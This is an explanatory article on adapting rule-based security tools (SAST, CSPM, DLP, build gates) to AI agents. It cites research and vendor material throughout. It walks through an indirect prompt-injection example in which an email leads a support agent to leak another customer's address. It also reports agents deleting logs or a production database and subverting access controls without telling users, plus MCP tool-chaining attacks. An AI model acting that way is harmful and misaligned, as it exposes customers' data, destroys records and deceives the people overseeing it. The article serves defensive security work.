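# Can rule-based application-security tools be adapted to AI agents?

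## What rule-based security tools check and what AI agents change

Application security, or AppSec, is the practice of finding and blocking flaws in software, and the term also covers the tools that do this. Two related kinds of tools developed alongside it. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks how a company has configured the computing it rents, and data loss prevention (DLP) keeps sensitive data from going where it should not. Most of these tools work by fixed rules. Someone describes in advance what a dangerous line of code, a bad setting or a forbidden transfer looks like, and the software compares each new case with that description, so the same case always gets the same verdict.

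AI agents fit this arrangement badly. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps towards a goal. It chooses those actions while it runs, based on whatever text it has been given, so nobody can list them beforehand. The same action, such as emailing someone a home address, may be the right response to one message and a data breach in response to another. Security vendors, government agencies and researchers mostly agree that the existing approach has to change, but they disagree about how much of it to keep.

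### What goes into the tools and what comes out

Static application security testing (SAST) analyses source code without running it, searching for patterns that its rules associate with known flaws, such as text from a web form that reaches a database query without being cleaned. It lists each finding with a file name, a line number and the suspect snippet for a developer to judge. OWASP, a non-profit that maintains much of the field's reference material, reports in *Source Code Analysis Tools* that SAST finds only a relatively small percentage of security flaws, raises many false alarms, has trouble with access-control mistakes, and often misses configuration problems because they do not appear in the code. These limits predate AI agents. A web application firewall (WAF) works on live traffic, comparing each incoming web request with known attack patterns and blocking the ones that match.

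A CSPM tool reads cloud settings, such as which storage is open to the public, which accounts may read which database, and whether logging is on. Elastic's *Cloud security posture management* describes a product that discovers a customer's storage, computing and access services and evaluates them against configurations recommended by the Center for Internet Security. AWS's *Understanding security checks and scores in Security Hub CSPM* describes Amazon's version, in which each check compares one cloud resource with the rules of one control and produces a finding of compliant or not compliant. Some checks run on a schedule and others run when the resource changes, and the tool calculates a security score from the findings. The checks evaluate what the settings allow and don't cover what anyone then does with those permissions.

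DLP checks content and its destination. Microsoft's Purview documentation describes policies that look for keywords, text matching a regular expression (a formal pattern, such as nine digits grouped like a US social security number), and supporting evidence near the first match. A rule combines content with circumstances, as in Microsoft's example of an email that contains 95 social security numbers and is addressed to someone outside the organisation. When the conditions are met, the tool can warn the user, block the message, block it but let the user override with a written justification, or quarantine a stored file. Purview also uses machine learning to recognise content, so such products are still rule-based at their core but no longer entirely.

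### How an agent works, and how an email can redirect it

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a text that contains the developer's instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as looking up order 1182. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before producing its next call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* has nearly the same definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the path through the steps in code. A reviewer can read a workflow's path before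 it runs, whereas an agent's path exists only afterwards, in its trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

The model doesn't access the database directly. It produces text that other software acts on, so ordinary code can check a request and refuse it before it takes effect. A gateway is a service between the agent and its tools that can do this. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that gives the gateway one format to read. How easily the gateway can check a request depends on the tool. "Refund $60 on order 1182" is easy to check, but if a tool runs any command the model writes, the gateway has to interpret a small program.

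Anthropic names customer support as one of two promising uses for agents, which can retrieve customer data and order histories and issue refunds. Suppose an online shop runs such an agent, and it also reads incoming emails and sends replies. Ann writes that her $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds her order, opens her record, refunds the $60 and emails her to confirm. A stranger with an ordinary customer account also writes to complain about a kettle, but further down the email is a sentence worded as an instruction to the agent, telling it to include the address and recent orders of another customer, Ben, in the reply. If the model follows that sentence, it calls the record lookup with Ben's customer number and then emails his details to the stranger. Both tool calls are well formed, and the shop gave the agent both tools on purpose.

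This is prompt injection, where the model treats some of the text an agent reads as an instruction. Security people call it indirect when, as here, the attacker can only write something that the system will later process. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, traces the weakness to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

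### Three problems under one word

The usual explanation for why old tools struggle with AI is that it is "non-deterministic". Palo Alto Networks' *Why Traditional Security Fails in the Age of Non-Deterministic AI* contrasts this with earlier decades, when "Input A led to Output B" and any other result was a bug or a breach. The term covers at least three problems that need different solutions.

One is variation, meaning that the same email can lead the same agent to different actions on different runs. In A10 Networks' *Why AI Security is an Architecture Problem*, a former penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to attack their systems, recalls first confirming that any vulnerability was repeatable. An exploit that worked once in ten tries was not a clean finding. With agents, one in ten may be normal, so a single passed test proves little. But variation is mostly a problem for testing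 and prediction. It does not affect a check outside the model that inspects the finished tool call. Removing variation would not help much with the stranger's email either, because a perfectly repeatable model that followed the injected instructions would hand over Ben's address every time.

The stranger's email works because of the second difficulty, that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes the same problem in older telephone switches, which took control signals on the line that carried callers' voices. Callers could control a switch by whistling until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. He finds the same fault in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by making the database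 treat the user's text as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. David C explains that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". "Confused deputy" is an older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

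Much of application security's success came from finding places where a programmer had forgotten to separate data from commands. A prompt has no such separation, so a tool can't look for places where the programmer forgot it.

The third difficulty is that the same action can be legitimate or not, depending on its purpose and circumstances. Opening Ben's record is correct when Ben has written in about his parcel but a breach when the stranger asks, even though the tool call is identical, down to the customer number. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an invented but realistic example. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch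 everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, and the logs are deleted.

This third problem also predates agents. A human clerk with a valid login can open an ex-partner's file. A DLP rule cannot determine from 95 social security numbers alone whether the outside recipient is a thief or the firm that runs the payroll, which is presumably one reason users can override the rule with a written justification. Agents remove the clerk's own sense that a request is odd, or at least replace it with a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence by writing to the model directly.

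### Fixed rules for unpredictable actors

Fixed rules can govern unpredictable behaviour, and companies have applied them to employees for decades. ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* reports a 2026 conference talk by Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius, who said that security teams have always dealt with both machines, whose behaviour they can forecast, and people, whose behaviour they cannot. Sysman concluded that AI combines the two and needs a rethink, but his observation also supports the more reassuring view that rules can work without prediction. For example, an employer can stop a clerk from paying out $5,000 by giving her an account that cannot approve the sum.

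The same mechanism works on an agent for the same reason. Deterministic enforcement means a check outside the model that always gives the same decision for the same request and policy, so the model's unpredictability does not affect how it decides. The check decides correctly only if it receives the relevant facts from a source the attacker does not control.

A rule can enforce a refund limit because the amount is a number in the tool call. Protecting Ben's record is harder because the call contains his customer number but nothing about who wrote the email. If the shop's own sign-in or ticket system gives the gateway the number of the customer the agent is serving, a rule that compares the two customer numbers stops the stranger, however persuasive the email was. If the gateway has to take the customer's identity from the email's text, or from the model's summary of it, the attacker can write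 "I am Ben". David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent handling the stranger's complaint can do only what the stranger could do with their own login. The rule also blocks some honest requests, such as one from a daughter who writes from her own account about her father's order.

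No tool call has a field that records whether the kettle was really cracked, so rules that check only those fields cannot determine it.

The facts a rule relies on can also become outdated. ASD's ACSC describes another hypothetical company, whose support agent sorts customer tickets and retrieves account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component, reviews its privileges poorly and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies argue that static role and permission checks often miss the context of decisions made at runtime, especially when the checks aren't repeated at each call. Checking permissions again at each call would have helped in this scenario, but not with the firewall logs, where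 the permission was current and still too broad.

### Strict and fuzzy rules, hard and soft enforcement

Only some rules suit a mechanical check. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo sorts policies on two scales. She defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified it. Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation don't qualify until somebody breaks them down into such requirements. The first scale describes a policy's definition, which ranges from strict, often in a formal language, to fuzzy, usually in ordinary prose. The second describes its enforcement, which ranges from hard, meaning deterministic and often with guarantees, to soft, meaning that a language model or other trained model makes the decision and may get it wrong.

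Baracaldo's examples show which kind of enforcement suits which policy. A list of forbidden words is strict, so a program can enforce it exactly. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a detector, a trained model that scores text or actions as safe or unsafe and can mistake either for the other. Removing social security numbers suits pattern matching. For preventing sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user, Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available for now, because researchers are still working out exactly what sycophancy is.

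Four rules for the shop's agent land in different places on her scales:

| Rule | Definition | Enforcement that suits it | Fact that decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $500 only | Strict | Hard: compare two numbers | The amount, in the tool call |
| Open only the record of the customer who wrote in | Strict | Hard: compare two customer numbers | The writer's identity, from the sign-in or ticket system |
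| Put nobody else's personal data in a reply | Strict for card numbers, fuzzier for a story told in prose | Hard pattern matching for the numbers, a soft detector for the rest | The reply's text, and whose data it contains |
| Refund only when the complaint is credible | Fuzzy | Soft: a model's or a person's judgement | The meaning of the email, photographs, past behaviour |

Baracaldo warns against combining a strict policy with soft enforcement, where the developer writes the rule into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Its appeal is that any policy can be written into a prompt. In her main example, a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. The right tool would have been a conventional access-control policy, which was available, enforced by a policy engine (a program that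 evaluates formal rules) at a point the agent could not bypass. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. Baracaldo cites experiments by Jha and colleagues in which agents ran into simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs that met an error, the agent went on to do something dangerous, such as subverting access controls, and in over half of those failures it never told the user. This rate applies to runs with an error, not to everyday use, but it is high enough to suggest that written instructions alone offer little protection.

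The rule "never share one customer's data with another" belongs in the shop agent's instructions as guidance, and Baracaldo does not object to it there. But it should not be the only safeguard that prevents the stranger from getting Ben's address.

Strict rules often stand in for fuzzy aims, which complicates the two scales. The shop wants to avoid paying out on false claims, and the $500 limit is the part of that aim a program can check. Hard enforcement guarantees that payouts stay within the limit, but not that the claims are true. A customer who talks the agent into paying out $499 for an intact espresso machine has broken no rule that the gateway enforces. Such permitted misuse, a harmful action that every rule allows, can happen even when all the hard checks work perfectly.

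### Replace the tools or adapt them

Palo Alto Networks' *The Pilot Trap* makes the bluntest case for replacement. It compares using older AppSec tools on AI to securing a self-driving car with a padlock, and calls the tool "irrelevant to the new threat surface". Two of its examples are fair. A code scanner will not detect tampering with a model's training, and a WAF is poorly suited to recognizing a message written to talk an agent out of its rules. These examples show that some tools miss some attacks, not that the tools are irrelevant. The third example, an agent that tries to delete a database, weakens the case for replacement. The post calls this "a governance failure", but Baracaldo uses the same kind of case to argue for classic access control. Palo Alto Networks sells an AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, and promotes it in the same post.

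In SC Media's *How autonomous AI agents break traditional security tools*, Bo Li, chief executive of Virtue AI, argues that tools that judge each action in isolation miss attacks that unfold over several steps. The shop's breach was such an attack, a lookup followed by an email, each harmless by itself. Li proposes a central enforcement point that evaluates every tool call before it runs. This is still a checkpoint, as in older tools, but it takes earlier actions into account. Virtue AI sells security for agents, so she too has a commercial interest in her argument.

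A10 Networks takes a middle position, describing every AI product as a conventional application with a probabilistic model inside it. It says engineers should harden the application, including its databases, logins and tool connections, by familiar means, but they cannot patch the model and have to contain it. A10 considers passing the model's output straight to a command line ordinary bad engineering. It therefore advises developers to treat the model as untrusted, validate each tool call against a strict format, and authorise each action independently of the model's recommendation. A10 is also a security vendor, although its post names no product.

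In *Agentic AI Security*, a post on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Novack (2025) divides threats to agents into those that existing controls can handle, those that need expanded controls and those that need new ones. He counts data loss prevention (DLP) and identity and access management among the existing controls that suffice, and input validation and supply-chain checks among those that need expanding. He says prompt injection, tool misuse and manipulation of the agent's intent need new controls. Of 25 threats on two OWASP lists, he assigns seven to categories that he added to a standard scheme for classifying threats. That count depends on how he sorted them, and a threat can fit an old category even if the old control doesn't work against it. His table of remedies for the "novel" threats also includes restricted privileges, human approval and adversarial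 testing, all of which security teams used long before agents. The post was contributed by Aiceberg, where Novack is a product manager and helps companies build explainability into their AI systems. Explainable AI is high on his list of new controls.

None of these four pieces reports a test of an older tool on an agent. Parties without a product to sell don't report one either, but they clearly favour adaptation. In January 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public for evidence on securing agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement among the commenters that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant and need adapting. This is a record of opinion, and agreement on "fundamentals" is weak evidence that older tools can be adapted, since a principle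 such as giving each program the least access it needs can remain sound even if every product built on it fails. Baracaldo likewise holds that the design principles of traditional access control still apply, though some of the software she recommends for applying them is IBM's own.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They also concede that the tooling has gaps and the standards are immature, so they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. None of the vendors gives this advice, which would probably rule out an agent that opens customer records and pays out money.

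## Scanning and testing an agent's code

Most of the shop's agent is ordinary code. Programmers wrote the loop, the functions that look up records and pay refunds, and the settings that connect those functions to the model. A SAST tool can analyze all of this but not the model, which the stranger's email passes through in the middle of its path.

### Following an email from source to sink

The simplest SAST rules look for a dangerous line of code, while taint analysis follows untrusted data through the program. Semgrep, which makes a taint-analysis scanner, describes the method in terms of sources, sinks and sanitisers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, such as a function that returns what a user typed. A sink is a function where that data can do harm, such as one that runs a database query. Assignments and function calls carry data from the source towards the sink, and a sanitiser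 is a step on the way that makes the data safe. The tool reports a finding when data can reach a sink without passing through a sanitiser. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, also accepts checks that return true or false, and stops tracking the data on the branch that such a check guards (GitHub, *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data*, 2026). The tools don't verify that the developer's sanitiser or check works.

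In the shop's agent, the source is the incoming email and the sink is the tool call that opens a record or sends a reply. The model sits between them, and "no code describes what happens inside an LLM call" (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Sightline*). Existing analysers therefore make one of two assumptions. Some assume that no data flows through the model, so they miss the stranger's attack. Others assume that everything the model read flows into everything it wrote, so they mark every tool call, including Ann's refund, as tainted by every email.

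The second assumption is closer to the truth. In code from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of the inputs that programs placed in prompts failed to reach the output. But a finding that appears for nearly every input gives a developer little information, and some of these flows are intended, as when Ann's complaint influences her refund. Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, estimates which inputs an output used from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier ones. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. It works on recorded calls rather than source code, so it is closer to the run-time data labels described in a later section. Even a perfect version would show only whether the email influenced the lookup, not whether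 it should have.

Untrusted text can also influence a tool call without being copied into it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points to agents that paraphrase what they read, or let untrusted text decide which tool to call next. If an email persuades an agent to issue an undeserved refund, the order number may be the only part of the email that appears in the tool call. No sanitiser can make the email safe for a model to read.

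Scanner makers have written rules for prompt injection anyway. GitHub announced one for JavaScript and TypeScript in July 2026, as part of CodeQL 2.26.0. According to GitHub's documentation, *System prompt injection*, the rule flags user-controlled text that ends up in a tool's description or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The developer can fix the finding in two ways. One is to check the text against a list of permitted values, which works for a choice between "pirate" and "teacher" but not for a complaint about a kettle. The other is to move the text into a message marked as coming from the user. The stranger's email would already be in such a message, so CodeQL would not flag the shop's code. One of GitHub's corrected examples also includes an instruction to the model never to follow other instructions in the user's text, which is the kind of safeguard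 Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please".

Psalm, an analyser for PHP, has a broader rule, *TaintedLlmPrompt*, which reports any user input that can reach a prompt, so it would flag every agent that reads customers' emails. Neither rule distinguishes a shop that compares customer numbers before opening a record from one that doesn't.

### What a scanner can still find

The analysis can restart at the model's output. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that treats this output as a new source and checks whether it reaches a dangerous function. Existing sanitisers work at this stage. For example, if the refund tool pastes the model's text into a database query, it creates an SQL injection vulnerability, which parameterised queries fix. The scanner also looks for passwords and access keys left in files, and checks MCP configuration files for overly broad file access, missing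 authentication and unverified servers.

On the researchers' own benchmark of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a Python scanner, found 11, both without false alarms. Much of the difference comes from missing rules. Semgrep found none of the ten flaws in MCP configurations and one of the twelve exposed credentials. New rules can close gaps like these without changing how scanners work.

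Missing authorisation is harder to detect because a general-purpose scanner has no information about who is entitled to what. The shop has that information and could write its own rule. The rule would treat the customer number in the model's output as the source, the record lookup as the sink, and a comparison with the customer number on the ticket as the only accepted check. The scanner would then flag any path to the lookup that skips the comparison. A clean result would show that the check is in the code, but not that the ticket system has identified the customer correctly.

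Ordinary flaws of this kind occur in the software that agents connect to. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran source-to-sink analysis on 39,884 repositories of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It then had an AI agent try to trigger each suspected flaw through natural-language requests, and confirmed 106 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The second step matters because a dangerous function is not necessarily a flaw. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) counted 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories of agent software and could trace an input to only 41% of them. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in practice. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and in the other 20 a safeguard held. These are too few cases to estimate how often such operations are exploitable.

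Scanners that examine one tool at a time also miss attacks that combine tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to write a blocked command to a file and the second to run that file. No line of code connects the two tools, because the model or the user chooses their order at run time. The paper's scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to propose such connections and fixed checks to reject those that the source code doesn't support.

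Zha and colleagues tested 100 servers and could reproduce 124 of SCAN-MCP's 150 reports in an isolated environment, including 19 of its 20 reports of dangerous combinations. They could reproduce 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports, none of them dangerous combinations, and 64 of the 126 reports from a language model working alone. Without its filters, SCAN-MCP found 44 more real flaws but produced 519 reports instead of 150. These fixed checks made the model's output usable but removed roughly a quarter of the confirmed flaws.

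A scanner like this would probably list the place where the shop's agent looks up a record and then sends an email. But the agent does the same thing for Ann, so the listing would show where a check belongs, not whether anything is wrong.

### Servers, skills and other parts from outside

Software composition analysis lists an application's open-source components in a bill of materials and checks them for known vulnerabilities. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity White Paper* (2025) describes an AI bill of materials, which lists components such as models and datasets. Cisco AI Defense, the company's AI security group, offers a free tool that compiles one from source code, as well as scanners for MCP servers and agent skills. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them.

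A bill of materials helps with known problems, but a newly published malicious skill won't be in any database. The harmful part may also be a sentence of plain English, so a scanner has to assess the content itself. Cisco's MCP scanner comes with ten sets of fixed patterns, which *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists under names such as "credential_harvesting" and "prompt_injection". Cisco's skill scanner adds code analysis, and both scanners can also use a language model to assess the content. Three teams outside Cisco have evaluated the scanners: Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026); Wang, Liu and colleagues in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026); and Sun and colleagues.

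| Test | Scanner and settings | Bad items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Skill scanner, any alert counts | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Skill scanner with a small language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | Skill scanner, instruction text only, only high or critical alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | MCP scanner with a language model as judge | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

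Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another. The test skills differed, but the settings probably explain much of the gap, since one team counted every alert and the other only serious ones. Adding a small language model made the scanner miss more malicious skills and raise more false alarms. A larger one might have helped. Truong-Le and colleagues' system, which uses a much larger model and also runs each skill in a sandbox, caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills with only five false alarms. Sun and colleagues attribute the MCP scanner's errors to a model that judged tools by their descriptions. They say it flagged powerful but harmless tools and missed real flaws in code that the descriptions didn't mention. Truong-Le's and Sun's teams were both comparing Cisco's scanners with systems of their own.

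False alarms are a bigger problem when malicious skills are rare. If 10 skills in 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with the rates in the table's first row would catch about nine of them and also flag about 545 of the 990 harmless ones. A reviewer would then open about 60 skills for each malicious one found.

Running several scanners doesn't settle whether a piece of code is safe, because they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Part of the reason is that scanners look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace had judged malicious, while the scanner SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector raised most of the warnings about skills that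 were merely suspicious. Blocking only the skills that every scanner flags would block almost none of them. In *Context Matters* (2026), all five scanners agreed on just 33 of 27,111 skills.

### Testing an agent whose answers vary

Dynamic testing means attacking a running application and examining what it does. Because an agent's actions vary from run to run, testers have to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

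The shop could send emails with injected instructions to a copy of its agent, with an invented customer in Ben's place, and count a failure whenever that customer's address appears in a reply. If the attack works one time in ten, a single test will miss it 90% of the time. The shop would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Suppose the shop does 300 independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is just under 1%. At any higher rate the chance is below 5%, so about 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.) The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that. At 10,000 runs a day, a 1% failure rate means about 100 failures daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the shop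 would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a reviewer read 120 files in which a scanner for MCP servers had found no problems, and found real problems in two of them. That is 1.7% of the files, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 5.9%.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. Running one email 300 times tests only that email, and even 300 different emails cover only the mix the tester wrote, so an attacker will look for something outside it. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the agent kept rewriting a harmful value into a harmless one and passed it on intact only after several rounds of rewording. A tester who had stopped at the first wording would have recorded a pass. Attackers can also repeat an attack. One that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100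 attempts. If the shop changes the model or its instructions, the old results no longer apply to the agent it is using.

Sandbox tests of skills have the same weakness. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one run without a malicious action doesn't show that a skill is harmless, because the agent running the test decides which permitted actions to attempt. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that testing can also be risky, because the scanner mcp-scan has to launch a server to inspect it, and any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. In the paper's experiment, mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 malicious servers that the researchers had built.

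### Security rules as advice to a coding agent

AppSec knowledge can also be used earlier, while an agent is writing code. Cisco's open-source Project CodeGuard packages security guidance for coding agents, and Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* reports the company's test of it. Two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-5, answered the same 2,717 programming requests, producing 5,434 pieces of code. One agent could also consult 22 security rules through an MCP server and was instructed to check for relevant coding guidelines before writing. Semgrep then scanned the results, as did CodeQL where it applied.

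The agent's code had 415 findings without the rules and 264 with them, a drop of 36%. In one case, the rules led the agent to use a safer format in place of a way of loading data that can execute an attacker's code. Findings fell from 107 to 65 on the requests that Cisco had written to match its rules. They also fell on two benchmarks that Cisco had not written, from 66 to 27 on the academic benchmark SecurityEval and from 242 to 172 on Meta's larger CyberSecEval.

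Bartlett acknowledges that scanners can miss real flaws and flag safe code, that no security expert reviewed each piece of code, and that most of the tests were single files rather than whole services. He also doesn't report checking whether the safer code still worked. Fewer findings probably mean fewer flaws of familiar kinds, but the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that Semgrep and CodeQL don't recognise.

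CodeGuard's rules only advise the agent, which decides whether to look up a rule, which one to read and how to apply it. Nothing in the set-up rejects the code if the agent gets this wrong. In Baracaldo's terms this is soft enforcement, even where the rule itself is strict. The 264 remaining findings are cases where the advice was missing, or the agent ignored or misapplied it, plus any false alarms from the scanners.

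### Keeping the scanner as a gate

The scanners that counted those 264 findings could also have blocked them. A build gate runs a scan whenever someone submits code and stops the build if the scan reports a serious problem. It treats code from agents and people the same way, and a coding agent can't persuade it to make an exception, provided the agent has no permission to change the gate's settings.

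In *Why Determinism Is Still a Necessity in Security*, Durnas argues that gates need tools that give the same answer every time. Developers stop trusting a scanner that reports 12 issues on Monday and 9 on Tuesday for identical code. A clean scan after a repair should mean the repair worked, and an auditor should be able to trace each finding to a written rule. Durnas also cites an informal test in which an AI model spent 17 minutes and 155,000 tokens on a flaw that Opengrep, a rule-based scanner, found in 30 seconds. One informal test is weak evidence, and Aikido, which hosts the post, sells security scanning and helps maintain Opengrep. Still, rule-based scanning is fast enough to run on every change, since Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds.

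Repeatable results can still be wrong. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, blocking every skill that Cisco's scanner flagged would have rejected over half of the harmless ones. Developers should therefore block builds only on rules that are seldom wrong, such as those for a leaked access key or for model output that goes straight to a command line. Zhang and colleagues' Agent Audit sorts its findings by confidence and labels only the highest level "BLOCK". A person or a language model can review less certain findings, and Durnas likewise has AI sort findings after the fixed rules have run.

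*Agentic Development Security*, by the analyst firm Forrester, argues that incremental improvements to the older tools won't be enough, partly because coding agents often produce services that don't check who is calling. Its proposals still include automated gates that apply a company's policies, as well as protection for MCP servers and skills. For the shop, the most useful gate may be one that enforces its own rule about customer numbers. If a coding agent removed the comparison with the ticket while tidying up the record lookup, the gate would stop the build before the change reached Ben's data.

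## Checking an agent's cloud configuration and permissions

A build gate can confirm that the shop's code compares customer numbers before it opens a record, but it can't confirm that this code is the only way to reach the records. The agent runs under an account with the shop's cloud provider. If that account can read the whole customer table, any other tool running under the account can read Ben's address too. These permissions are settings, so checking them is the job of cloud security posture management (CSPM).

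### From an inventory to a ranked list

A CSPM tool first uses read-only access to the cloud provider's programming interfaces to list databases, servers, networks and identities (human or software accounts that can hold permissions). This step does not rely on the model. The open-source scanner described in cloud-audit's *AgentCore Security* checks agents on Amazon's cloud this way, using only calls that list resources or fetch their settings.

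The tool then links the items in a graph. In the shop's case, lines would run from the support mailbox to the agent, from the agent to its identity, and from that identity to the customer database. Wiz, a cloud security company, connects agents to identities, workloads and data in such a graph. Rules can then apply to whole paths, such as any route from the internet to personal data.

Most rules still concern a single setting. A typical one, in AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, requires the runtime in which Amazon hosts an agent to use a private network. AWS rates a violation as high severity.

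The last step is to rank the violations so that staff know where to start. The simplest way is to assign each one a fixed severity. Google Cloud also simulates the paths an attacker could take and scores findings and valuable resources by how exposed they are.

### Adding agents to the inventory

Vendors sell the extension to agents as AI security posture management. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes it as part of the company's CSPM plan. The steps stay the same, but the inventory changes. For each agent, Microsoft records the instructions, tools, data sources, triggers and owners, the permissions the agent has requested and received, the MCP servers it connects to, and how those servers' credentials are set up.

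Microsoft (2026) publishes ready-made queries for ten common mistakes in agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little code. The queries find agents that anyone can use without signing in, that have passwords written into them, that are published but have been dormant for 30 days, or whose owners' accounts are disabled. Another query finds agents that run on their maker's credentials, which give every user the maker's access. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent that has more than half of the ten mistakes, which a support employee connects to a company database through MCP and publishes without authentication.

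AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM* is closer to older cloud checks. It covers encryption, private networks and whether an agent gateway requires authorisation for incoming requests, but none of its controls checks what an agent's tools can do together. Google Cloud includes agents and MCP servers among the high-value resources in its attack simulations. It also detects agents with excessive permissions, though not in its Standard tier. Google Cloud's *View security findings* also mentions "toxic combinations", such as a highly privileged agent with exposed data.

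All these checks depend on a complete inventory. Google Cloud identifies an MCP server only if it is in the company's agent registry. A server that an employee launches on a laptop is harder to find and may have more access than its description suggests. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that such servers run with the file permissions of the host machine, regardless of what the user approved in the agent's window. Its scanner flagged file access in 787 of 4,806 servers that had no file-system label. Many of these servers probably have a legitimate use for that access, such as saving notes between sessions, so the paper treats the mismatch only as a reason to look closer.

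An agent's credentials need the same attention. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that, of the security plugins for Microsoft's Copilot it covers, 75% supported access keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth2, a standard for issuing tokens with limited scope. Anyone who copies a long-lived key can use it until someone replaces it, so the key's permissions matter even when the agent is idle.

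### Permissions that pass one at a time

Suppose the shop has followed all the usual advice. Its agent would pass ordinary posture rules on each permission:

| Permission | Why it passes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the support mailbox | The agent signs in with its own identity, and the shop logs access | Text from strangers |
| Read customer records | The database is private, encrypted and read-only for the agent | Private data |
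| Send replies | The agent uses an approved email service | A way out |
| Pay refunds under $500 | The payment service enforces the limit | The power to change something |

With the first three permissions together, the agent can follow instructions in the stranger's email to read Ben's record and send out his address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) argues that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta drew partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's third property is broader than his because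 it includes changing state, so an agent that can issue refunds has it even if it can't send email.

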